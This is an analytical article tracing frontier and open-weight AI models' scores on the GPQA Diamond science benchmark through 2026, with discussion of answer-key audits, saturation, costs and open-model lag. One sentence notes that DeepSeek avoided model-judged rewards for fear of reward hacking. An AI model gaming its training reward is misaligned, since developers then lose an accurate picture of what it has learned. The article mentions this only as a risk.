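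GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn (2025) wrote that the launch showed how OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead. Windows Report's *OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but it's not much of an upgrade from GPT-4o* was also critical, but the OpenAI table it reprints lists Diamond scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-4.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4o. That gain of about 35 questions put GPT-4.5 level with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

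On Diamond, GPT-4.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini at high effort. On AIME, which the same table also reports, it closed only about a third, scoring 36.7 percent to o3-mini's 87.3. More pretraining probably gives a model more scientific knowledge, which helps on Diamond, while competition mathematics depends more on long step-by-step reasoning.

Grok 3 did even better without long reasoning, scoring 75.4 percent, almost as high as the released o1. xAI said it had trained the model with ten times the computation of earlier leading models. *Go Grok Yourself* took the result as a sign that scaling up pretraining still helped, "though at great cost". Some of the gain may instead have come from the reinforcement learning xAI also gave Grok 3, since behavior learned in that training could carry over when the reasoning mode is off.

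OpenAI's next model without long reasoning, GPT-4.1, came out in April and scored 66.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9 percent in May with extended thinking turned off. The best score without long reasoning was therefore about 75 percent in the spring of 2025, nine points below that of the best reasoning model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. R&D World gives its single-attempt score as 84.0 percent, nearly four points above Grok 3's. This was almost as accurate as Claude a month earlier, when Anthropic had selected each of Claude's answers from 256 attempts.

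*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, claimed that it led on GPQA "without test-time techniques that increase cost, like majority voting". With that condition, the claim was correct for released models.

An upgraded version in June scored 86.4 percent. The September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 58.1 percent in Google's tests, so the company's best score had risen 28 points in about nine months.

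The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the causes only in general terms. Google made large training runs more stable, which improved the model before any reasoning training, and spent more computation on reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards came from checks that a program can run, as in DeepSeek's work. Others came from a model that judged the replies, a method DeepSeek had avoided for fear of reward hacking.

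The Gemini Team also tested its models with different limits on thinking and found that accuracy on Diamond rose with the limit. Comparing three models in its report shows more clearly what reasoning contributed, because Gemini 2.0 Flash answers without long reasoning while the other two reason first.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.2% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
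| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.8% | 72.0% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 88.0% | 54.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.6 points higher than 2.0 Flash on Diamond even though it recalled slightly fewer facts. OpenAI's first reasoning models had shown the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered twice as many SimpleQA questions as 2.5 Flash but only about seven more Diamond questions. SimpleQA covers facts of all kinds, so the two models may be closer in their knowledge of science than their SimpleQA scores suggest.

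Google checked for contamination by searching its training data for text that matched test questions. It also looked for passages with a similar meaning, which could catch reworded questions, and used models to help find such passages.

### o3, o4-mini and Claude 4

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April with a score of 83.3 percent, less than a point below Gemini's March score. The smaller o4-mini, released the same day, scored 81.4 percent, about four questions fewer than o3. In early June, Google DeepMind's price list had o3 at $40 per million output tokens, about nine times o4-mini's $4.40.

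Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May, fell short of the record. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.6 percent with extended thinking, 1.4 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini Team lists the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 at 75.4 percent, almost three points less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference amounts to five or six questions and may be due to chance.

Anthropic had priorities other than Diamond, and had already said that it optimised Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for mathematics and computer science competitions and more for practical business tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, both Claude 4 models solved over 72 percent of the problems in single attempts, compared with 69.1 percent for o3 and 59.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Diamond, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by o3 and then the Claude 4 models.

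Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's score for it as 74.9 percent, the same as Opus 4's score without extended thinking. The Opus 4.1 run probably didn't use extended thinking either, so its score should not count as a drop from the 79.6 percent that Opus 4 scored with extended thinking.

### Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy

xAI presented Grok 4 in July. Epoch AI gives xAI's own Diamond score as 87.5 percent, 1.1 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured 87 percent in its own runs. Artificial Analysis also found Grok 4 in front. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, it scored higher in that firm's test than Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer.

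xAI's 87.5 percent for Grok 4 and Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably ordinary single-attempt scores rather than majority votes like the one in the argument over Grok 3. They were 0.5 and 1.6 points above Epoch's own results. These small gaps are better evidence than Epoch's statistical test, which found no sign of majority voting but detects only gaps of about two standard errors, or 4 points for Grok 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining attempts had raised Opus 4's score by just 3.7 points, so the test could miss a similar gain.

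xAI turned parallel attempts into a product with Grok 4 Heavy. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes it as a $300-a-month version of Grok 4 in which several agents (copies of the model that each work on the problem) collaborate on hard questions. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the agents settle on an answer by "comparing notes" instead of voting. An agent with the right answer could in principle persuade a majority that has it wrong, which a vote doesn't allow, but a confident agent with a wrong answer could also persuade the others.

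In June, Google also gave trusted testers an experimental mode called Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in which the model develops several hypotheses in parallel and criticises them before it answers. Scores from combined attempts had come from a laboratory experiment in February, but by the summer they could come from a product on sale, though at a much higher price than the ordinary model.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and called it a significant leap in intelligence over all its previous models. Its gain over o3 on Diamond was small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a GPT-5 score of 85.7 percent at high effort without tools, which is 2.4 points, or about five questions, above o3. GPT-5 scored 0.7 points below the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.8 points below Grok 4.

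Epoch AI's own runs put the three models in the same order, with Grok 4 at 87 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8 and GPT-5 at 84.5. The standard errors were between 2.0 and 2.6 points, so GPT-5 and Gemini were effectively tied, and Grok 4's lead was uncertain.

Even GPT-5's improvement over o3 could be due to chance. Suppose GPT-5 got ten questions right that o3 missed, and o3 got five right that GPT-5 missed. That would produce the five-question gain, but two equally good models would split those 15 questions at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time.

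GPT-5 improved on o3 more in mathematics than on Diamond. It scored 94.6 percent on the 2025 AIME, where o3 had scored 88.9, which halved the number of errors. Errors fell by more than three-fifths on HMMT, a harder mathematics contest, but by only about a seventh on Diamond. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions by subject experts, was also modest, from 20.2 to 24.8 percent. Many of the Diamond questions that o3 still missed may have depended on specialised knowledge.

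Epoch AI has since recorded a best score of 97 percent, so about a tenth of the questions were still within reach of a model better than o3 and GPT-5. This rules out, as the main explanation, the possibility that the two models had already answered nearly all the questions with correct answer keys.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o had scored 53.6 percent at its launch, 32 points below GPT-5's 85.7 percent, but users of the default did not always get the model that earned the higher score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them for each request. The published score is for the reasoning model at high effort, which OpenAI described as the upper bound of what a user might experience.

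### Fewer tokens

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 with thinking did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens, on tasks that included graduate-level science. OpenAI seems to have put much of its progress on this kind of question into using fewer tokens rather than getting more answers right.

OpenAI's claimed range of token savings covers several quite different tasks, and its text gives no token counts for Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, with o3 at high effort, the saving was only 22 percent. The largest savings may therefore come from lower effort settings than the one that produced the 85.7 percent score.

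### GPT-5 mini and nano

Developers could also use two smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI's figures for these and its older models show how size and reasoning affected the scores. None of the models used tools on these tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 94.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.3% | 91.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.2% | 85.2% | 8.7% |
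| o3 | 83.3% | 88.9% | 20.2% |
| o4-mini | 81.4% | 92.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 46.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0% | 40.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.3% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5 mini was the best value for this kind of question. It scored 82.3 percent, 3.4 points below GPT-5, at a fifth of the price ($2 per million output tokens instead of $10). Before Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in March, that would have been the highest single-attempt score of any released model.

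GPT-5 nano, which cost 40 cents per million output tokens, scored 71.2 percent. This was almost the same as GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had scored earlier in the year, and slightly above the roughly 70 percent that OpenAI had measured for experts with PhDs. Nano scored 11 points below GPT-5 mini, while mini scored 3.4 points below GPT-5.

In each of the three size tiers, the GPT-5 model scored 17 to 21 points higher than the GPT-4.1 model. Most of that difference probably comes from reasoning, though OpenAI has not said whether the two models in each tier have the same number of parameters or share a base model.

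Nano also fits the pattern of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models. It scored 39 points higher than GPT-4.1 on AIME but only 5 points higher on Diamond.

### Did GPT-5 pro set a record?

OpenAI claimed a new record on GPQA for GPT-5 pro, with 88.4 percent without tools. This version thinks for longer and uses parallel test-time compute, so its score is comparable to the multi-attempt scores of Grok 3 (84.6 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (84.8 percent), not to the single-attempt scores. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts GPT-5 pro makes or how it combines them.

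It was about two questions higher than Grok 4's 87.5 percent and one or two higher than the o3 preview's 87.7 percent. The claim is correct for both comparisons, but both leads are too small to mean much.

Grok 4 Heavy is a fairer comparison, because it also works in parallel and xAI had been selling it for a month. It would have matched GPT-5 pro if its agents had added 0.9 points to the ordinary Grok 4's score. Combining attempts had added at least 3.7 points for Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 pro scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5. If Heavy had removed the same share of errors as GPT-5 pro did, about a fifth, it would have scored around 90 percent. OpenAI's claim to the overall record is correct only if Heavy's extra agents added less than 0.9 points, which would be unusual, though gains tend to shrink near the top of the scale.

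## Scores after GPT-5, August 2025 to December 2026

Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score on GPQA Diamond above 90 percent in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of new models, measured it at 91.7 percent and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 95.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra has the top score in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 96.3 percent. It missed about seven of the 198 questions, and some of those may have a wrong answer in the key. Both firms have since retired the test.

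### From 88 to 96 percent

Vals AI's ranking is the most convenient record of this period because the firm gave every model the same prompts. It tested each model once with no worked examples and once with five. The published scores seem to be averages of the two runs, since nearly all of them equal a whole number of right answers out of 396.

| Model | Vals AI's score | Questions wrong, average of two runs |
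|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 28.5 |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 95.5% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.7% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 9.5 |

For GPT-5 and Grok 4, these scores are within a point of the developers' own, but Vals AI measured o4-mini at 74.5 percent, seven points below OpenAI's figure.

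Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 got the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro then made 9 errors per 198 questions, down from 16.5 for those two models. No other model had beaten it when Vals AI last updated the ranking on 1 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with one fewer correct answer out of 396.

Other sources put Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly lower. DemandSphere, which tracks benchmark results, listed it at 94.3 percent in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 92.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3. These are probably the developers' own figures. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, also uses 91.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and notes that developers report most such scores themselves. Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.1 percent, according to LabIndex, which collects facts about benchmarks. The three results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by at most three questions, but its lead over Opus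 4.6 is 3.0 points in DemandSphere's list and 5.8 points in Vals AI's.

Among the top-scoring models, a higher price no longer means a higher score. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens, scored 93.4 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs $3.75, scored 94.4 percent, answering two more questions correctly. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3 percent, about two questions behind GPT-6 Astra.

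Scores still depend heavily on test settings. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.1 scored 86.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking turned on, scored 81.6 percent. These scores are 21 and 10 points above the Inspect Evals results from December 2025, probably because the Inspect Evals runs gave the models little or no time to reason.

### What the last questions are

A model that scores 96.3 percent gets 7.3 questions wrong on average, and one that scores 97 percent, as Epoch AI has recorded, gets about six wrong. Some of these questions are probably hard in the way their writers intended. The most likely subject is organic chemistry, since three-quarters of o1's errors were in chemistry and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already got nearly all the physics questions right in early 2025.

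Some GPQA Diamond questions may have the wrong answer in the key, or no single right answer. As models improve, they miss fewer sound questions, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of their errors.

An audit of a different test shows how large that share can become. *BioEVAL* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed 40 questions from its bioengineering benchmark in a single shuffled list. Twenty were the questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, and the other 20 were ones that every model had got right. The specialists recommended keeping 15 of the 20 easy questions but only 4 of the 20 hard ones. They wanted to revise 14 of the hard ones and remove 2, though a question that needs revising does not always have a wrong answer key.

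Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for incorrect answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Their data include 165 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, so if they do worse, the key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel describe the chance that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key to question i as

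$$P_i(\theta)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta-b_i)\big)$$

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model answers correctly with probability $c_i$, which is about a quarter if it guesses among four options. An extremely strong model answers correctly with probability $d_i$, which should be close to 1 if the question is sound.

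Land and Bikel then fit the formula to each question twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. In the second version, the chance starts at $c_i$ and falls towards zero as ability rises. We would expect that pattern if the answer key is wrong and strong models know the right answer. They flag the question if the second version fits the models' answers better.

They flagged 6 of the 165 questions. At the same rate, the full set would have about seven, the same number that GPT-6 Astra still gets wrong, though they may not be the same questions. A wider group of 14 of the 165 is also doubtful, because getting one of these questions right was only weakly related, or unrelated, to a model's score on the rest of the set.

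Some of the six flagged questions could be sound. As Land and Bikel acknowledge, if weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option, the pattern of answers is the same as for a wrong key. They also report that 95 percent of their 200 most suspicious questions, across all seven benchmarks, had wrong labels, but that figure is of little use for judging Diamond. A language model did most of the checking, and Land and Bikel counted all the GPQA keys as correct because the questions are hard to judge without expert knowledge.

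### What a faulty key means for scores above 95 percent

Epoch AI's estimate of bad questions was higher. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI judged at least 90 percent of the questions valid and about 8 percent, or 16 questions, possibly invalid. LabIndex puts the resulting ceiling on scores at roughly 95 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3 percent is already above that, so the ceiling can't be a strict one. A model can match a faulty key by luck, or by guessing what the writer had in mind. Suppose F questions are faulty, and a model answers all the others correctly and matches the key on a fraction g of the faulty ones. Its score is

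$$1-\frac{F(1-g)}{198}$$

The table gives the score of such a model in two cases, and the value of g it would need to reach 96.3 percent.

| Faulty questions | Score if it never matches the faulty keys | Score if it matches a quarter of them | Share it must match to score 96.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.5% | 97.3% | none |
| 10 | 94.9% | 96.2% | 27% |
| 16 | 91.9% | 93.9% | 54% |
| 20 | 89.9% | 92.4% | 63% |

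If 16 questions have bad keys, GPT-6 Astra's answers must match more than half of those keys. That would be strange where the key is plainly wrong, because a model that solved the question correctly would choose a different option. One explanation is that fewer than 16 keys are wrong, as Land and Bikel's result suggests. Another is that many of the "possibly invalid" questions are only vague, and a good model can pick the answer the writer intended. A model could also have learned the key from its training data.

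A rise from 95 to 97 percent, or four questions, is poor evidence that a model has become better at science. A model could gain those four by solving hard chemistry problems or by reading flawed questions the way their writers did, and the score would be the same. A model that got better at spotting errors could even lose points. The standard error at this level is about 1.5 points, so chance could also account for some of the rise.

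### Evaluators move on

Using data through March 2026, Amin found that GPQA Diamond still distinguished between models that other tests could not separate. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, scored within 1.3 points of each other on that test, but their Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points. DemandSphere made a similar case in April, comparing Diamond with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the broad MMLU exam. Leading models' scores ranged from 80 to 94 percent on Diamond and from 83 to 90 percent on MMLU-Pro.

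Epoch AI had earlier written that Diamond had "a bit more juice left", as LabIndex quotes it, but by May it had changed its view. Its article *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated" after "remarkable staying power", and uses it as the main example of a kind of test that no longer works. Such tests consist of text, a program can grade them easily, and human experts can do each task within several hours. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. Test designers could use images, set much longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or ask for things no human can yet do, such as solving open problems in mathematics.

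Vals AI archived GPQA Diamond and stopped running it on new models, giving saturation as the reason. In its final ranking, 26 models from nine developers score above 90 percent, and the top ten are within 2.3 points of each other. GPT-6 Astra is not among them.

Artificial Analysis kept the test longer in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Diamond had a weight of 6 percent in version 4.1, according to LabIndex. Version 5.0 leaves it out, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now describes it under "Legacy Evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro and the 2025 AIME.

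Unlike Diamond, none of the nine tests in version 5.0 of the index is multiple-choice. Six let the model use tools, and five are private, which makes it harder for their questions to leak. Science now accounts for a quarter of the index. Most of that comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer, and the rest from research-level physics problems. The test most like Diamond is a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, in which the model writes its own answers.

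Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An expert review like the one for *BioEVAL* could settle how many of Diamond's hardest questions have wrong answer keys.

### The falling price of a given score

The cost of reaching any particular score kept falling while the top scores levelled off. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI, use GPQA Diamond as their example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that a score of 75 percent cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold drop.

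The 75 percent in this example is not an ordinary score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the research, explains that Epoch measures it from the level of blind guessing, so that guessing counts as zero:

$$\frac{0.8125-0.25}{1-0.25}=0.75$$

A model therefore has to answer 81.25 percent of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the same threshold.

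The starting date also looks wrong. Roodman and Bye name the first model as o3, but the model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 was o3-mini, which scored at most 79.7 percent in OpenAI's tests, below the threshold. The released o3 scored 83.3 percent. The cost of 30 cents per question also fits o3. At o3's early price of $40 per million output tokens, that buys 7,500 tokens, and Vals AI found that o3 used about 5,200 per question. At o3-mini's price, it would buy 68,000, far more than o3-mini normally used. If the model was o3, which came out in April 2025, the 725-fold drop took about 15 months.

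The cost fell because tokens became cheaper and the model used fewer of them. Vals AI lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20 per million output tokens, about a 33rd of o3's early price. At that price, 0.04 cents pays for only about 330 tokens, roughly a 22nd of the 7,500 that o3 used. Part of the fall in token prices did not require a new model, because OpenAI later cut o3's own price to $8 per million output tokens, a fifth of what it had been.

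Higher scores cost more to reach, but the cost of reaching a given score has fallen. Four models in Vals AI's ranking are tied at 91.67 percent. The last column below is a rough estimate that treats all tokens as output.

| Model | Tokens per question | Output price per million tokens | Approximate cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23,570 | $14.00 | 33 cents |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 8,110 | $15.00 | 12 cents |
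| Gemini 3 Pro | 8,370 | $12.00 | 10 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9,850 | $1.20 | 1.2 cents |

Luna matched Gemini 3 Pro's score about eight months later at roughly an eighth of the cost. By these figures, Luna's cost per question rises about thirtyfold as its score increases from 81 to 92 percent, mainly because it reasons for much longer.

Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of achieving a fixed score fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price in the Diamond example fell much faster, partly because prices fall fastest when a score is new. Roodman and Bye find a drop of 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price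 of GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year.

These rates apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches the score, which few customers do. Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests. Tom's Hardware notes that costs fell more slowly on the tests in which Epoch varied the questions at random, which suggests that such training accounts for some of the decline.

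*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a different method and estimated a much slower fall in prices. It combined about 21,000 listed prices with benchmark scores and found that, across the whole market, the price of a model of constant quality roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

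The number of tokens used per question has since started to fall, at least on Diamond. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 20,600 tokens per question, and Claude Opus 5 used 5,000. Anthropic charges the same price per token for both, so the cost per question fell from about 52 cents to 13 cents, while the score rose by almost four points.

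## Closed and open-weight models compared, 2024 to 2026

Closed models have set every record on GPQA Diamond since GPT-4. Open-weight models have reached the same levels, usually two to seven months later. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 93.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, is listed at 94.3 percent.

### From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3

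The table follows the leading open-weight models, with a few others for comparison. Scores marked "about" are approximate.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 51% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | about 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 71.5% |
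| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | about 81% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3, later thinking version | Alibaba | July 2025 | about 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | about 87.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 91.2% |
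| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 93.5% |

Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, came out a day after Llama 3.1 405B and scored about the same. Mistral published no GPQA Diamond score for it, but endorsed an outside evaluator's figure of 48.6 percent. Epoch AI ran its own tests and measured 49 percent in one set of runs and 51.3 percent in another.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, released in September 2024, scored 49.0 percent, similar to Llama 3.1 405B, with about a thirteenth as many parameters.

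The next large gains came from reasoning training. R1 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek's May update added almost ten more. Models that answer without a long chain of thought also improved. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 75.1 percent for one such model, about the same as Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 scored with their reasoning modes off.

The figure for Kimi K2.5 is worked out from another number. Amin compares models' Diamond scores with their scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, using a threshold equal to the square root of 0.97 times the Diamond score. The threshold for Kimi K2.5 is 92.2 percent, so

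$$\text{Diamond score}=\frac{0.922^2}{0.97}\approx 0.876$$

The same calculation gives 85.2 percent for MiniMax M2.5, from another Chinese developer.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares the scores of K3 and GLM-5.2 with those of four closed models. K3 tied with GPT-5.5, scored 0.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5 and scored 0.6 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each difference amounts to two questions or fewer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 91.72 percent, one question more than GLM-5.2.

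Epoch AI's independent tests support the open-weight developers' earlier scores. Its results for R1 and Qwen3 were within half a point of the published ones, and its result for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points lower, a difference within the range expected from chance.

### How long open models took to reach each level

For measuring the lag, a closed model counts from the day customers could use it, and an open-weight model from the day its developer released the weights. Public previews count, so the table below includes o1-preview and QwQ-32B-Preview, but it omits the o3 preview of December 2024 because it was not public. Scores are for one attempt per question, or an average over single attempts, and exclude majority votes.

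| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4.6 months |
| 60% | o1-preview, September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 2.5 months |
| 70% | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 80% | Grok 3 (Think), February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 3.2 months |
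| 90% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, or an earlier model | 7 months at most |

Small differences in scores can change these lags substantially. Claude 3 Opus reached 50 percent in Anthropic's tests but only 48 percent in Epoch AI's. Using Epoch AI's scores for both closed and open-weight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first closed model above 50 percent, and Llama 3.1 405B followed only 33 days later.

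The lag at 60 percent depends on whether preview models are counted. Without QwQ-32B-Preview, the first open model at that level is R1, with a lag of 4.3 months, because DeepSeek-V3 fell two questions short. Counting majority-vote scores would make the lag 5.3 months, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2 percent with voting in June 2024.

Grok 3 (Think) exceeded 80 percent by less than one question. Treating Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first closed model clearly above that level would shorten the open-weight lag to about two months. Counting the o3 preview would lengthen it to more than five months.

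The lag at 90 percent may be shorter than seven months. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and DeepSeek previewed its V4 model days later, according to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*. If either model reached 90 percent, the lag was about five months.

*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (baoilleach, 2026) notes that Autopoiesis, a new company, reported an earlier closed-model score of 92.4 percent for Aristotle X1 Verify in August 2025. The public could not use the model and nobody had independently checked the score, so this comparison excludes it. Including it would make the lag about ten months.

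Release dates can be ambiguous too. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own service in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms their release. Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. Such delays lengthen the lag even when the model is ready.

### Why the gap in points shrinks faster than the gap in months

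The gap between closed and open-weight models has changed much more in points than in months. This table compares their best single-attempt scores on six dates, mostly as the developers reported them.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.4% | Llama 3.1 405B, 51% | 8 points |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 75.7% | DeepSeek-R1, 71.5% | 4 points |
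| Early May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 71.5% | 12 to 13 points |
| Mid-August 2025 | Grok 4, 87.5% | DeepSeek-R1-0528, about 81% | 6 to 7 points |
| Late January 2026 | GPT-5.2, 92.4% | Kimi K2.5, about 87.6% | 5 points |
| Late July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3% | Kimi K3, 93.5% | 1 point |

Most of these dates fall soon after an open-weight release, when the gap is small. The gap can be much wider just before a release. In Epoch AI's tests, o1 scored 20 points higher than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model Epoch AI had tested at the time. R1 then reduced the gap to about five points.

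Suppose open models follow exactly the same path as closed ones, but L months later. If S(t) is the best closed score at time t, the gap in points is

$$S(t)-S(t-L)\approx L\times S'(t)$$

where S′(t) is the number of points the best closed score is gaining per month. When that score stops rising quickly, the gap shrinks, even if open models are as many months behind as before.

Scores on a test like Diamond tend to follow an S-shaped curve, starting near the guessing level c and levelling off at a ceiling d. For the standard version of this curve, the speed is

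$$S'=k\,\frac{(S-c)(d-S)}{d-c}$$

where k is a constant. Take 25 percent for guessing and 97 percent, the best score Epoch AI has recorded, for the ceiling. Scores then rise about six times faster at 61 percent than at 94 percent. A lag worth 12 points in the middle of the scale is worth only about two points near the top.

Kimi K3 scored less than a point below Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been out for five months. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Diamond but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores are still far from the ceiling. Moonshot AI lists 43.5 percent for K3 on that exam and 53.3 percent for Fable 5. The company also acknowledges that K3 trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

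Open-weight models had already caught up with closed models on older tests. RedMonk (2026) found that by late 2024 DeepSeek's model effectively matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An open model from IBM's Granite series with only 8 billion parameters reached 93 percent in 2026.

The gap in months also becomes hard to measure near the ceiling. K3's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points for a single run. Lowering the score by that amount would put K3 about level with Gemini 3 Pro, from eight months earlier, while raising it by the same amount would put K3 ahead of every closed model in the table.

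### Estimates from many tests

Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open models lag behind closed ones, mostly by combining Diamond with other tests. In its first report, in November 2024, it estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. According to TIME, Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. On Diamond alone, open models caught up somewhat sooner. Thirteen months after GPT-4's launch, Llama 3 70B scored 38 percent, five points above GPT-4 in Epoch AI's tests, though a difference of that size could be chance.

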